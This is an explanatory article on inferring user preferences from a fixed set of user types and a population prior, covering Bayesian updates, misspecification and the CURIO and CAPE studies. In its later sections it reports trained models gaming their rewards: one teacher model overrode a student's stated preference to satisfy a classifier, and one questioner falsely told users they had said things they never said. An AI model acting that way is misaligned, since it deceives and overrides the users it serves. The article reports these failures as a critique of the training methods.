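# Fixed sets of user types and population priors in preference inference

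## What does it mean to assume that a user is one of a known set?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from their choices, ratings or statements. Recommender systems, robots and AI chat assistants all do it, and they commonly start from a description of the kinds of people they might meet. Suppose a chat assistant's designers allow for two kinds of user, one who wants short answers and one who wants detailed ones. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split to illustrate a population with diverging tastes. A person who wants one line when asking about a recipe but several paragraphs when asking about a medicine fits neither description. The assistant will still place this person somewhere between "short" and "detailed", because its designers gave it no other options.

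### One update, worked through

A *user type* is a hypothesis about a user that fixes what they prefer and how they tend to answer. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all users the system can represent, here a list of two. Before the conversation starts, the system gives each type a probability learned from other people, and these probabilities make up the *population prior*. The *response model*, which statisticians call the likelihood, gives the probability of each possible answer from each type. When an answer comes in, Bayes' rule combines prior and response model into the *posterior*, the updated probabilities:

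P(type | answer) = P(answer | type) × P(type) / P(answer)

P(answer) is the sum of the numerator over every type in the space, so dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 70 per cent of earlier users preferred short answers and 30 per cent preferred detailed ones, and that each type picks its favoured length 80 per cent of the time. The assistant shows a new user one answer of each length, and the user picks the detailed one. The numerator is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "short" and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "detailed". The posterior for "detailed" is therefore 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 63 per cent. That figure is the prior for the next round, and a second detailed choice raises it to 87 per cent.

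The same arithmetic gives odd results for the person who asks about recipes and medicines. Each detailed choice multiplies the odds on "detailed" by four, and each short choice divides them by four. After five of each, the probability of "detailed" is back at its starting value of 30 per cent. If medicines come up more often, so that the person makes eight detailed choices and four short ones, the probability passes 99 per cent, and the assistant answers the next recipe question with several paragraphs, even though this person prefers short answers about recipes. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the probabilities of the listed types must add up to one, so no run of answers can lower the probability of the list as a whole.

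### Pairwise choices and reward models

The figure of four in five was an assumption. Systems that learn from paired choices usually derive such figures from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score r and sets

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two objects with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a gap of 1.39 gives the four-in-five probability used above. Only the gap matters, so paired choices can't reveal the absolute level of the scores. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, write the same model with a positive "worth" for each object in place of exp(r). They also describe its extension to full rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best object, then the best of those left, and so on.

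A *reward model* is a function, in current AI usually a neural network, that takes a response and returns a score. Developers fit it by finding the scores that make a record of human choices most probable, then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it ordinarily fits one reward function for everybody. In the 70/30 population above, 62 per cent of all choices favour the short answer, so the fitted gap is 0.49 in favour of short. This matches neither group, because the true gaps are 1.39 in opposite directions. A *personalised reward model* avoids this averaging by scoring responses for a particular user, so it needs a way to represent who the user might be.

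### Three forms of the assumption

The simplest representation is a finite list. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a flight-booking task. Each flight has four features (departure time, duration, stops and price), and a simulated user's preference for each feature takes one of five values from −1 to 1. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who is indifferent to all four features. The paper's "Bayesian Assistant" starts with equal probability on all 624 and applies Bayes' rule exactly each time the user picks one of three flights. On new sets of three flights, its recommendations match the user's choice 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, while random guessing would match it 33 per cent of the time.

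In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each simulated student one of two learning styles. *HyperTrace* (2026) describes a system that instead keeps a weighted list of hypotheses in plain English, such as a preference for concise implementation details. In the latent-class models that statisticians use for surveys and peer review, each person belongs to exactly one of K classes. Pearce and Erosheva estimate K rather than fixing it in advance, but they still place each person in exactly one class.

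Other systems replace the list with a continuous quantity and a distribution over its values. Poddar and colleagues' Variational Preference Learning, for example, infers a vector for each user from a few of their choices. A continuous space contains infinitely many possible users but can still leave some people out, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) show in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. Their robot arm represents a person's wishes as continuous weights on features of its movement, such as its distance from the table. If the designers have included no feature for distance from the person's body, no setting of the weights describes someone who wants the arm to keep away from them.

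The remaining form has no written list or distribution. A developer asks a large language model to guess what the user wants, and the guess reflects whatever the model's training has made likely. Van Steenkiste and Linzen report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that untuned models often behave as if everyone wanted the cheapest option. Good recommendations based on such a default can be mistaken for learning. When Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to act as users, untuned models recommended well after a single interaction and then failed to improve. The researchers attribute this to people's fairly predictable tastes in flights. On the simulated users, whose tastes covered all 624 combinations evenly, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 45 to 51 per cent over five rounds, and that of the small model Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 per cent.

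An unstated prior is hard to inspect. *Value of Information* (2026) asks the model to state a probability for each candidate on a list and to restate the probabilities after each answer, with no fixed response model connecting the two. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that beliefs elicited by asking directly often conflict with answers the user has already given. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) elicits the prior indirectly by running GPT-4 through repeated chains of prompts. These chains should settle on samples from the prior if the model updates on the contents of a prompt roughly according to Bayes' rule.

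An untuned language model may not hold any probabilities about the user, in which case its "prior" only describes how it tends to answer. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, trained linear readouts on the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B during the flight task. In a version fine-tuned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, they recovered an approximation of the assistant's posterior from the middle layers. They found no sign of it in the untuned version.

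### Three failures that look alike

All three forms can go wrong in three ways, and discussions of personalisation often run them together.

In the first case, the user is *outside the model*, meaning that no hypothesis in the space describes their preferences. This is called misspecification. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a woman pushes the robot arm away from her body. The robot doesn't represent distance from her body, but it does represent distance from the table, which the push also changes, so it concludes that she wants the arm closer to the table. A full probability distribution over the weights does not help, because it leaves out the possibility that no hypothesis is right.

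An *atypical user* has a type that is in the set but has a low probability under the population prior. Suppose only 1 per cent of earlier users preferred detailed answers. A new user who prefers them must then make four detailed choices in a row before "detailed" becomes the more probable type, compared with one choice under the 30 per cent prior. This person gets worse service for a while, but further choices will correct the error if the prior for their type is above zero and the response model is right.

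Finally, the response model may be wrong about how users answer, even if the space contains their preferences. The Bayesian Assistant of Qiu and colleagues assumes that a type always picks its highest-scoring flight. If a person picks another flight through inattention, the probability of their true type drops to zero, and no later answer can raise it because Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability by the likelihood of each new answer. The human participants did make choices inconsistent with the preferences they had stated. Every system did markedly worse on them than on simulated users, and the fine-tuned language models beat the exact Bayesian calculation.

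People can also depart from a response model on purpose. Someone who knows that a system is learning from them may exaggerate to teach it, for instance by picking a very long answer to signal a mild preference for detail. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a robot that cannot tell whether a person is teaching or acting naturally. They proved that taking the behaviour literally is the more robust assumption.

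It can be impossible to tell these failures apart using only the user's choices. The person with the recipes and the medicines made eight detailed choices out of twelve. If a designer lowered the response rate from four in five to two in three, a slightly careless "detailed" user would fit this record perfectly. Only the link between topic and choice reveals the real preference, and an assistant that does not represent topics cannot detect it.

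### M-closed and M-open problems

Statisticians have terms for whether a list of models contains the true one. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced them in *Bayesian Theory* (1994), where M stands for the set of models under comparison, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) restate the definitions in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. A problem is *M-closed* if one of the listed models generated the data, although nobody knows which. It is *M-open* if the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list but cannot write it down because they lack the time, expertise or computing power. In the intermediate *M-complete* case, the analyst has a fuller model in mind but works with the list because it is easier to compute or explain.

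A system has a *closed hypothesis space* if it fixes the space in advance and assumes that it contains the true user. The system then treats every user as an M-closed problem, which is correct for the atypical user but not for a user outside the model. Strictly, it is also incorrect when the response model is wrong, because a "model" in the M-closed sense covers the user's answers as well as the preferences behind them.

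Whether a problem is M-closed changes what the probabilities mean. In an M-closed problem, "30 per cent detailed" is the chance that this user is of the detailed type. If the user is known to be of neither type, it is the probability of something known to be false. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, says that outside the M-closed view, assigning probabilities to the models "does not make sense". *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges this problem and considers the M-open setting more realistic for economics, but still assigns the probabilities, as most of that literature does.

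One can defend this by reading the probabilities as weights on useful approximations, but Bayes' rule does not keep the weights spread out. Yao and colleagues point out that, as data accumulate, Bayesian averaging over a list that lacks the true model puts all its weight on the entry whose predictions come closest to the truth. The worked example is a small case of this. "Detailed" gets 99 per cent because it predicts the record better than "short" does, though both may predict it poorly.

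### Why designers accept the assumption

The fewer types there are, the fewer choices it takes to tell them apart. If there are only two and both choose consistently, one choice can separate them. With 624 types, five rounds are not enough to identify every user, even if all of them choose consistently, because five choices among three flights can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 different records. The Bayesian Assistant still reaches 81 per cent accuracy because users with similar tastes usually pick the same flight.

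The number of possible users grows quickly as features are added. On the same five-point scale, two features give 24 users and eight give 390,624. When Qiu and colleagues varied the number of features, they sampled at most 1,000 users for each number. For a web-shopping task with real products, they could not construct an exact Bayesian assistant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has the same problem with requests in ordinary language, which are too numerous to list, so it uses a language model to propose a handful of candidate intentions. According to the paper, trustworthy versions of the prior and the response model may not be available.

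Enlarging the space also has a limit that more computing power does not remove. Bobu and colleagues favour richer models, but they argue that any model will eventually fail to capture the motive behind some human actions. Designers of the chat assistant could fit the person from the opening example by adding a third type, who wants short answers about recipes and detailed ones about medicines. But everyone who picks a detailed answer about a medicine would then have to make another choice, about a recipe, before the assistant could infer how long its answers on cooking should be.

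## How do conversational systems use user types to learn preferences?

What a conversational assistant says or asks affects what the user reveals next, so it needs a way to choose useful questions. Two recent systems do this with a model of the kinds of people they might meet. Wan and colleagues train a language model with a reward that increases as a classifier gets better at identifying the user's type. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, leave the language model unchanged. They fit a small statistical model to other people's preferences and use it to choose questions for each new user.

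### The user's type as a hidden state

Wan and colleagues introduce their method with an example in which a language model teaches a student about the respiratory system. If the model opens with hands-on activities, it suits a student who likes them but disappoints one who learns best through stories. If it first asks how the student prefers to learn, it can suit either student.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. The state sₜ is the conversation up to turn t, the action aₜ is the model's next reply, and a reward function scores the reply. Wan and colleagues add a user type u, which stays the same for the whole conversation and affects both how the user responds and how much reward a reply earns. The full state is then the pair (sₜ, u), but the model observes only sₜ, which makes the process *partially observable*.

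Since the type is hidden, the model works from a belief bₜ(u), which gives each type in the set a probability. After each exchange the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

bₜ₊₁(u) ∝ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u) × bₜ(u)

This is the same update as in the previous section, with bₜ as the prior for this turn and T as the response model. T also depends on aₜ, the model's latest message. For example, a student who says "fine" after the teacher announces an experiment reveals less about their preferences than one who asks for an experiment unprompted.

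A sharper belief is useful because the model scores each reply by its expected reward, Σ bₜ(u) R(sₜ, aₜ | u). Suppose a lesson in the student's preferred style has a reward of 1 and a lesson in the other style has a reward of 0. If each style is equally likely to be the preferred one, either lesson has an expected reward of 0.5. If the student's answer raises the probability that they prefer stories to 90 per cent, a story lesson has an expected reward of 0.9.

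Wan and colleagues' experiments use a frozen classifier built on Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, rather than computing this update explicitly. The classifier assigns each listed type a probability based on the conversation so far, though their method allows any function that does this. The list of types is therefore explicit, but the prior and the response model are implicit in the classifier's weights.

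### A reward for learning about the user

Ordinary reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model that asking questions increases reward, but Wan and colleagues give two reasons why it tends not to. First, the reward for personalisation arrives only at the end of the conversation, so the model has little information about which early remarks led to it. Second, some kinds of user are more common in the training data, so a model can get a fairly high average reward by serving the majority and never exploring what other users would like.

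Their remedy, called CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective), adds a reward at every turn. It depends on a *potential* φ(b), a number that measures how good the current belief is. The reward for a turn becomes

Rᵇ(sₜ, bₜ, aₜ) + γφ(bₜ₊₁) − φ(bₜ)

where Rᵇ is the expected reward defined above and γ, slightly below one, discounts later turns. Wan and colleagues define three potentials. In the table, u* is the user's true type and N is the number of types. The two right-hand columns give the extra reward, with γ set to one and natural logarithms, when the belief moves from an even split to 90 per cent for stories.

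| Potential | Formula | Student prefers stories | Student prefers hands-on activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | b(u*) − 1/N | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Log-accuracy | log b(u*) + log N | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| Negative entropy | Σ b(u) log b(u) + log N | +0.37 | +0.37 |

Each formula contains N so that the potential is zero when the classifier assigns equal probability to every listed type, which is equivalent to guessing at random. The log-accuracy potential penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily than it rewards a correct identification. The entropy potential measures only the classifier's certainty, so a given level of certainty produces the same value whether the classifier is right or wrong.

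The accuracy potentials require the user's true type, u*, because b(u*) appears in both formulas. The researchers know this type for simulated users because they assigned it. Training on real people would require someone to assign each person a type, and a person who fits none of the types has no u*. The finished model doesn't need labels because it receives no rewards after training. The entropy potential doesn't need them even during training. It is the average of the log-accuracy potential over all types, weighted by the classifier's own probabilities, so it equals the expected log-accuracy potential if those probabilities were correct.

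When the reward is the change in a potential φ rather than its level, the intermediate terms cancel over a conversation of T turns and leave γᵀφ(b_T) − φ(b₀), so the model gains nothing by losing track of the user and then identifying them again. Wan and colleagues rely on a 2013 theorem by Eck and colleagues that adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem applies to a conversation without end, where γᵀφ(b_T) shrinks to zero. In a conversation that ends, this term acts as a final bonus for having identified the user, unless the designers set the last potential to zero.

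### Results with simulated users

Wan and colleagues tested CURIO on two tasks. In Exercise Recommendation, the model acts as a health adviser that talks with a user and then recommends a fitness strategy. Another language model plays the user, based on a profile of 20 attributes, 5 of which affect which strategy is correct. Relevant information includes age, personality and injuries. Each profile determines one correct strategy, and the model receives its final reward only if it recommends that strategy.

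Before reinforcement learning, a model trained to imitate example conversations succeeded 54 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning over whole conversations raised this to 68.5 per cent, and the best CURIO model reached 87.5 per cent. Wan and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model did worse on new users because it had memorised links between superficial details of the training users and particular strategies. CURIO rewards questions that distinguish one user type from another, and these remain useful with new users.

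This setting favours the method because every user has a correct answer, the answer follows from facts the user can state, and the simulated user's profile does not change. The gain of 19 points shows that the extra reward can teach a model to ask for information it needs, but it does not show whether people's tastes can be inferred in the same way.

The other task, Education Dialogue, is closer to preference inference in the ordinary sense. A teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student who has one of two learning styles, called "story telling" and "hands-on activities" in the July 2025 revision of the paper. Gemini, another Google model, read pairs of conversations and judged which teacher had adapted better to the student's true style. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no difference from ordinary reinforcement learning.

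The model rewarded at every turn for the level of the accuracy potential beat the ordinary model in 92.09 per cent of comparisons. The win rate was 75.95 per cent when the reward was the change in log-accuracy, and 57.28 per cent when it was the change in accuracy. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.25 per cent for the change in accuracy, so the benefit of that reward is less settled than the general finding that accuracy-based rewards improve personalisation.

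The reward with the highest win rate was not the best for the lesson as a whole. Gemini also compared the quality of the conversations, and it rated most CURIO models somewhat lower than the baseline, which had ordinary training. The drop was smaller for models rewarded for changes in a potential than for those rewarded for its level. But Gemini rated the conversations of the model rewarded for changes in log-accuracy significantly higher than those of the baseline and every other CURIO model.

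Rewarding the level of accuracy, rather than changes in it, may distort a lesson. Suppose the belief in the student's true style rises from 50 to 90 per cent after the first reply and stays there for ten turns. A reward for changes adds 0.4 once, while a reward for the level adds 0.4 ten times, or 4 in total, which could outweigh the reward for teaching well. Rewarding the level also encourages the model to display the student's style at every turn, which a judge looking for signs of personalisation would notice.

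### How the entropy reward failed

Models trained with the entropy rewards did very well with one type of student and badly with the other, a difference hidden by averages over both types. In one case, a student said they preferred stories, but the teacher model insisted on hands-on activities anyway. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". The model had learned to make the classifier certain that every student belonged to the same type, so it received the full reward without teaching in two styles.

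An exact Bayesian belief would have offered no such opportunity. Take the chat assistant from the previous section, which starts with a 30 per cent probability that the user prefers detailed answers. The user has a 38 per cent chance of picking the detailed answer, which would raise that probability to 63 per cent, and a 62 per cent chance of picking the short one, which would lower it to just under 10 per cent. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is exactly 30 per cent. The same holds for any question, provided the prior and the response model are right, so an assistant can expect to become more certain of the user's type, but not of a particular type it has picked in advance.

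The classifier in the experiment evidently did not follow this rule. It reads the whole conversation, including the teacher's side, so it may classify a student as hands-on because the teacher filled the lesson with activities. A correct response model would give less weight to a student's compliance after the teacher had pressed for activities. With an accuracy-based reward, pressing for activities raises the model's reward for students who really prefer them and lowers it for students who prefer stories.

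When the reward for the lesson did not depend on the student's type, the ordinary model learned a different shortcut. It converged on a merged style called "role-playing video", which matched neither of the two true styles but scored highly with a judge that was not given the student's type.

### Information gain before and after an answer

The entropy reward is a version of *information gain*, the change in the system's beliefs about the user that an answer brings. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one type has all the probability, and one bit when two types are equally likely. CURIO scores an answer after it has arrived. A system that wants to choose its next question must work with an average over the answers it might get:

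Expected gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

For the chat assistant, the 70/30 prior has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the user picks the short answer, the entropy falls to 0.46 bits. If the user picks the detailed one, it rises to 0.95 bits, because a 63/37 split is closer to even than 70/30. The expected gain is 0.24 bits.

The two outcomes show another difference between rewarding certainty and rewarding accuracy. When a user who prefers detailed answers picks one, that choice is good evidence and more than doubles the probability of the true type. A reward for changes in log-accuracy gives 1.07 bits for this choice. A reward for changes in entropy deducts 0.07 bits, because the assistant has become less certain. The penalty arises with users of the less common type, because the assistant must first lose its confidence in the common type.

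Expected gain also depends on which differences between users the system can represent. If both types would answer a question the same way, asking it has zero expected gain. The assistant with two types would therefore assign no value to asking whether the preferred length varies by topic, although that question would help the person who wants short recipes and long explanations of medicines.

### Learning a model of the population first

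Bose and colleagues use expected information gain to choose questions. Their system, CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), is meant for a *cold start*, when an assistant knows nothing about the person asking. In their example, a physical therapist and a patient without medical training both ask how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and clinical protocols and the patient wants simple advice, but neither will say so unless the assistant asks.

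CAPE describes such preferences with a list of *criteria*, such as conversational tone or the use of real-world examples. A person rates each criterion from 1 to 5 or has no preference about it. Before it interacts with a new user, the system learns from other people's complete profiles, which give their views on all the criteria that matter to them. The profiles show how common each preference is and which preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one helps the system predict the other.

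Bose and colleagues built this population model in two ways. The Gaussian-mixture version has K user types, each with its own probability for every possible rating of every criterion. It assumes a person's ratings are independent once their type is known, so it can update the types' probabilities after each answer, as the chat assistant does. To predict a rating for a criterion it has not asked about, the system averages the types' predictions, weighted by each type's probability.

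The version based on Bayesian linear regression has no user types. For each criterion, it predicts a person's rating from their ratings of the other 14 in the model. Each of those 14 supplies two inputs, one for whether the person has answered and one for the rating, so each regression has 28 inputs and, with a constant, 29 weights. Across roughly 400 criteria, this comes to about 12,000 weights. The "user vector" is a record of the answers so far, and the Bayesian uncertainty is about the weights. The system calculates how much a question would reduce the variance of its predictions for the remaining criteria, rather than calculating entropy over types.

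CAPE's regression version beat its mixture version on every dataset and produced all the main results. Those results are therefore evidence for learning from a population, and only indirectly for sorting people into types. The population still shapes every prediction through the weights, which are the same for all users.

In one of the paper's examples, two users want an explanation of why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both about conversational tone, which one rates 5 and the other rates 1. It then asks the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions, because people who dislike a casual tone usually like formality. After five questions, it has found all three preferences of each user. A person who disliked a casual tone but loved jokes would get the same second question as the formal user, and CAPE's predictions for everything it had not yet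 asked about would also shift towards formality.

### What the questions added

The experiments used PrefDisco, a benchmark by Li and colleagues (2026) in which language models play users with assigned preferences. The tasks come from MedQA (medicine), AIME (competition mathematics), SocialIQA (social situations) and CommonsenseQA. Each has 100 problems, with 50 users per problem. CAPE asked five questions, predicted the user's full profile and passed it to GPT-4.1, which wrote the response. GPT-4.1 also judged how well the response matched the user's true preferences.

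Scores run from 0, for a response written with no knowledge of the user, to 100, for one written from the user's true profile. For the comparison with reinforcement learning, Bose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, to ask questions, using a reward based on the final response. The "population average" method uses no questions and gives everyone a response based on the average preferences of other people.

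| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama, no training | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Bose and colleagues report in their abstract that CAPE beat reinforcement learning by 12 points, but the population average is a more informative baseline. It beat reinforcement learning by 7 points without any questions, and CAPE's five questions added about 5 points. On this benchmark, knowing what other people wanted provided roughly three quarters of the possible benefit of personalisation.

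The researchers ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time, to find where the remaining gain came from. Without the learned links between preferences, the score stayed near the population average however many questions the system asked. With the links, the system closed 24 per cent of the remaining gap after five questions when it chose them adaptively, and 21 per cent when it chose them at random. Adaptive choice saved the user about one question compared with random choice.

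Results in an appendix suggest that information gain contributes even less. On the judge's original scale of 1 to 5, random questions scored within 0.01 of the best adaptive strategy on all four datasets, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On AIME, always choosing the question with the highest information gain scored 4.34, compared with 4.36 for random questions. Bose and colleagues conclude that what the system infers from an answer matters far more than which question it asked.

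This result is striking because a random question is unlikely to be about something the user cares about. A user in these tests cares about 2 to 4 criteria on average. If all of them are among the 15 in CAPE's model, a random question has a 13 to 27 per cent chance of being about one of them, and five questions will find about one on average. The system must infer the rest from the answers to neighbouring questions and from the population. The result may not hold for people whose preferences are not linked in the usual ways, since only direct questions can reliably reveal what they want.

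### Why reinforcement learning did poorly

Bose and colleagues attribute the weakness of reinforcement learning to its feedback, a single score at the end of each conversation that doesn't show which of the five questions helped. A complete profile gives the system separate feedback on each criterion. With 20 criteria, there are 1,860,480 ways to ask five different questions in order, and the number grows exponentially with the number of questions. The number of profiles that the mixture version needs grows only in proportion to the number of types, criteria and possible ratings, and doesn't depend on how many questions the system later asks.

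In the experiments, the trained questioner largely stopped adapting its questions to users' answers. On AIME, it asked every user the same questions in the same order. When two users answered the same question differently, it changed its next question in 0 to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 39 to 62 per cent for CAPE. An appendix lists eight users with different preferences who all got the same three opening questions for one medical problem, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. According to the main text, these matched none of the users' preferences, but the appendix lists error prevention as a preference of one of the eight.

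A variant trained with more talkative simulated users learned to attribute invented statements to them. Its questions began with "You mentioned" or "You also mentioned" when the user had mentioned no such thing, and the simulated user accepted the claim. CURIO's controlling teacher arose in a similar way. In both cases, training rewarded a model for its effect on a second model, which did not object as a person might have.

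These failures are evidence against the particular training methods. They are weaker evidence about what stronger language models can do, because an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama does not represent the assistants people now use well. Bose and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would use reinforcement learning to choose the questions, while CAPE's population model stayed fixed and supplied a reward after each answer, much as CURIO's classifier does.

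### Which users the tests cover

When preparing the benchmark, Bose and colleagues dropped preference criteria that appeared in 10 per cent or more of the tasks, so that the system could not succeed by learning a few questions that are always useful. They also dropped criteria held by fewer than 3 users, which is too few for a valid statistical estimate. The first step makes the test harder, while the second makes it easier and excludes any preference held by only one or two people.

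CAPE was trained on 80 per cent of the problems and tested on the other 20 per cent. The test shows that CAPE can handle a new task, but it doesn't hold out a group of people, unlike the tests on unseen users discussed later. All the profiles also come from the same benchmark, so the population that supplied the prior closely resembles the test population. A company that learned its prior from early adopters and then released the assistant to everybody would not have that advantage.

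Bose and colleagues don't separate users by how common their preferences are, in either the main experiments or the appendices. The margins of error beside the scores describe variation between repeated runs, not between people. An average of 80.8 could come from nearly equal scores for everyone, or from nine users in ten scoring 87 and the tenth scoring 25, which is about what the untrained Llama achieved. The paper states that a response designed for the average preferences "fails users whose preferences deviate from the average", and it names over-reliance on inferred preferences as a risk, but it doesn't measure how often CAPE's own inferences fail such users.

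Such a breakdown was useful in CURIO's evaluation, where the difference between the two types of student revealed the failure of the entropy reward. The comparison was easy because there were only two types, both on the classifier's list. The simulated users in both studies also have stable preferences and answer consistently with them. Bose and colleagues note that real people are noisier and less consistent, and that their preferences change. They recommend that an assistant tell users when it has used inferences to personalise a response and let them correct those inferences.

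## What happens when the user fits none of the types?

The chat assistant's two types are A, who picks the short answer 80 per cent of the time, and B, who picks it 20 per cent. This time the assistant starts with equal probability on each. The real user is again the person who wants short answers about recipes and detailed ones about medicines. Two thirds of their questions are about recipes, and on either topic they pick the length they prefer 80 per cent of the time, so overall they pick the short answer 60 per cent of the time.

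After 20 questions, the user has picked 12 short answers and 8 detailed ones. Each choice shifts the odds by a factor of four, as before, so the four extra short choices make the odds 4⁴, or 256 to 1, in favour of type A. The assistant gives type A a probability of 99.6 per cent. Entropy has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.04, so a reward for reducing entropy, like the one Wan and colleagues tested, would reach 96 per cent of its maximum.

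The assistant is almost certain that the user is type A, but type A describes this user poorly. It gives the exact record of 20 choices a probability of 1.8 in ten million, whereas a model that treats every choice as a fair coin toss gives it 9.5 in ten million.

### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where the posterior goes in such cases. The result depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the truth would. If p*(x) is the true probability of answer x and p_θ(x) is its probability under type θ, the divergence is

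D(p*‖p_θ) = Σ p*(x) log [p*(x) / p_θ(x)]

It is zero if the type gives every answer its true probability, and positive otherwise. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, state Berk's result for a finite list of hypotheses. As answers accumulate, the posterior almost surely concentrates on

θ* = arg min D(p*‖p_θ)

which is the type, or types, with the smallest divergence from the truth. Their version assumes that the answers are independent draws from one fixed source, that every type starts with some probability, and that no type rules out an answer the user might give.

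In the example, the divergence is 0.15 bits for type A and 0.55 bits for type B. The logarithm of the odds is the sum of one term for each answer and a term for the prior. By the law of large numbers, the average answer term approaches the difference between the two divergences, which is 0.40 bits in favour of A. Twenty typical choices therefore add 8 bits, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2⁸, or 256.

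Only the difference between the divergences affects the odds. If both divergences were much larger by the same amount, the assistant would still become certain of A at the same average rate. The fair coin, with a divergence of 0.03 bits, is far closer to this user than either type, but it is not on the list. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes a posterior probability near one as meaning only that a model "seems less useless than the rest".

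Continuous hypothesis spaces can have the same problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the posterior again concentrates near the points allowed by the prior that have the smallest divergence, so a larger space helps only if it contains a hypothesis closer to the user.

Bayes' rule converges on a single type even when a mixture of types would match the user's overall rate exactly. Two thirds of type A and one third of type B gives a 60 per cent chance of a short choice, which is this user's true rate. Bervoets and colleagues prove that a slower learner would find this mixture. After each answer, the learner moves its probabilities only part of the way to those given by Bayes' rule, and the steps shrink as answers accumulate. But the mixture predicts 60 per cent short choices for both recipes and medicines, so the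 learner gets the overall rate right without learning what the user wants. A mixture's rate also can't fall outside the range of its types' rates, so for someone who picks short answers 95 per cent of the time, the best mixture is type A alone.

### Two equally wrong types

Now suppose the user asks about recipes and medicines equally often, and so picks the short answer half the time. Types A and B are then equally far from the truth. Berk's result confines the assistant's posterior to the tied hypotheses but doesn't guarantee that it stays near 50 per cent for each, and his paper includes an example in which the posterior never converges.

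The assistant's odds on A are 4^d, where d is the number of short choices minus the number of detailed ones. For this user, d follows a random walk. It keeps returning to zero but moves further away in between, so the assistant swings between near certainty about one type and near certainty about the other. The chance that the assistant gives one type a probability above 99 per cent is 50 per cent after 20 choices and 76 per cent after 100.

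Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox. They wanted to explain why Bayesian methods give evolutionary trees probabilities close to 100 per cent even when different analyses of the same data support conflicting trees. Their simplest case has a fair coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. After 1,000 tosses, one hypothesis has a probability above 99 per cent in about 73 per cent of datasets. After a million tosses, this happens in 99 per cent of datasets, and each hypothesis is favoured half the time.

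An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but near-ties cause similar trouble. When Yang and Zhu changed the 40 per cent hypothesis to 42 per cent, it became the less wrong of the two, so its probability was bound to approach 100 per cent with enough tosses. After 1,000 tosses, though, the worse hypothesis still had a probability above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of datasets. The problem arose only when the hypotheses erred in opposite directions, as types A and B do. In the original example, where the user picks short answers 60 per cent of the time, there is a 6 per cent chance that 20 choices will leave the assistant more than 99 per cent sure of type B.

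Contrasting types make this overconfidence more likely. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, showed that the log odds between two regression models vary more from one dataset to another when the models' best approximations to the truth are further apart, so comparing a few widely separated models is especially risky. Their proof covers linear regression, but the example behaves the same way. If the two types picked short answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the same 20 choices would give odds of only about 5 to 1, even though one type would then match the user's overall rate exactly.

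The effect also appears in published research. Oelrich and colleagues re-examined a comparison of nine models of the economy in which one model had received a probability of 99 per cent. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35 per cent of the resamples, a single model received a probability above 99 per cent, but it was not always the same model, and five of the nine did so at least once.

### Questions that miss the third possibility

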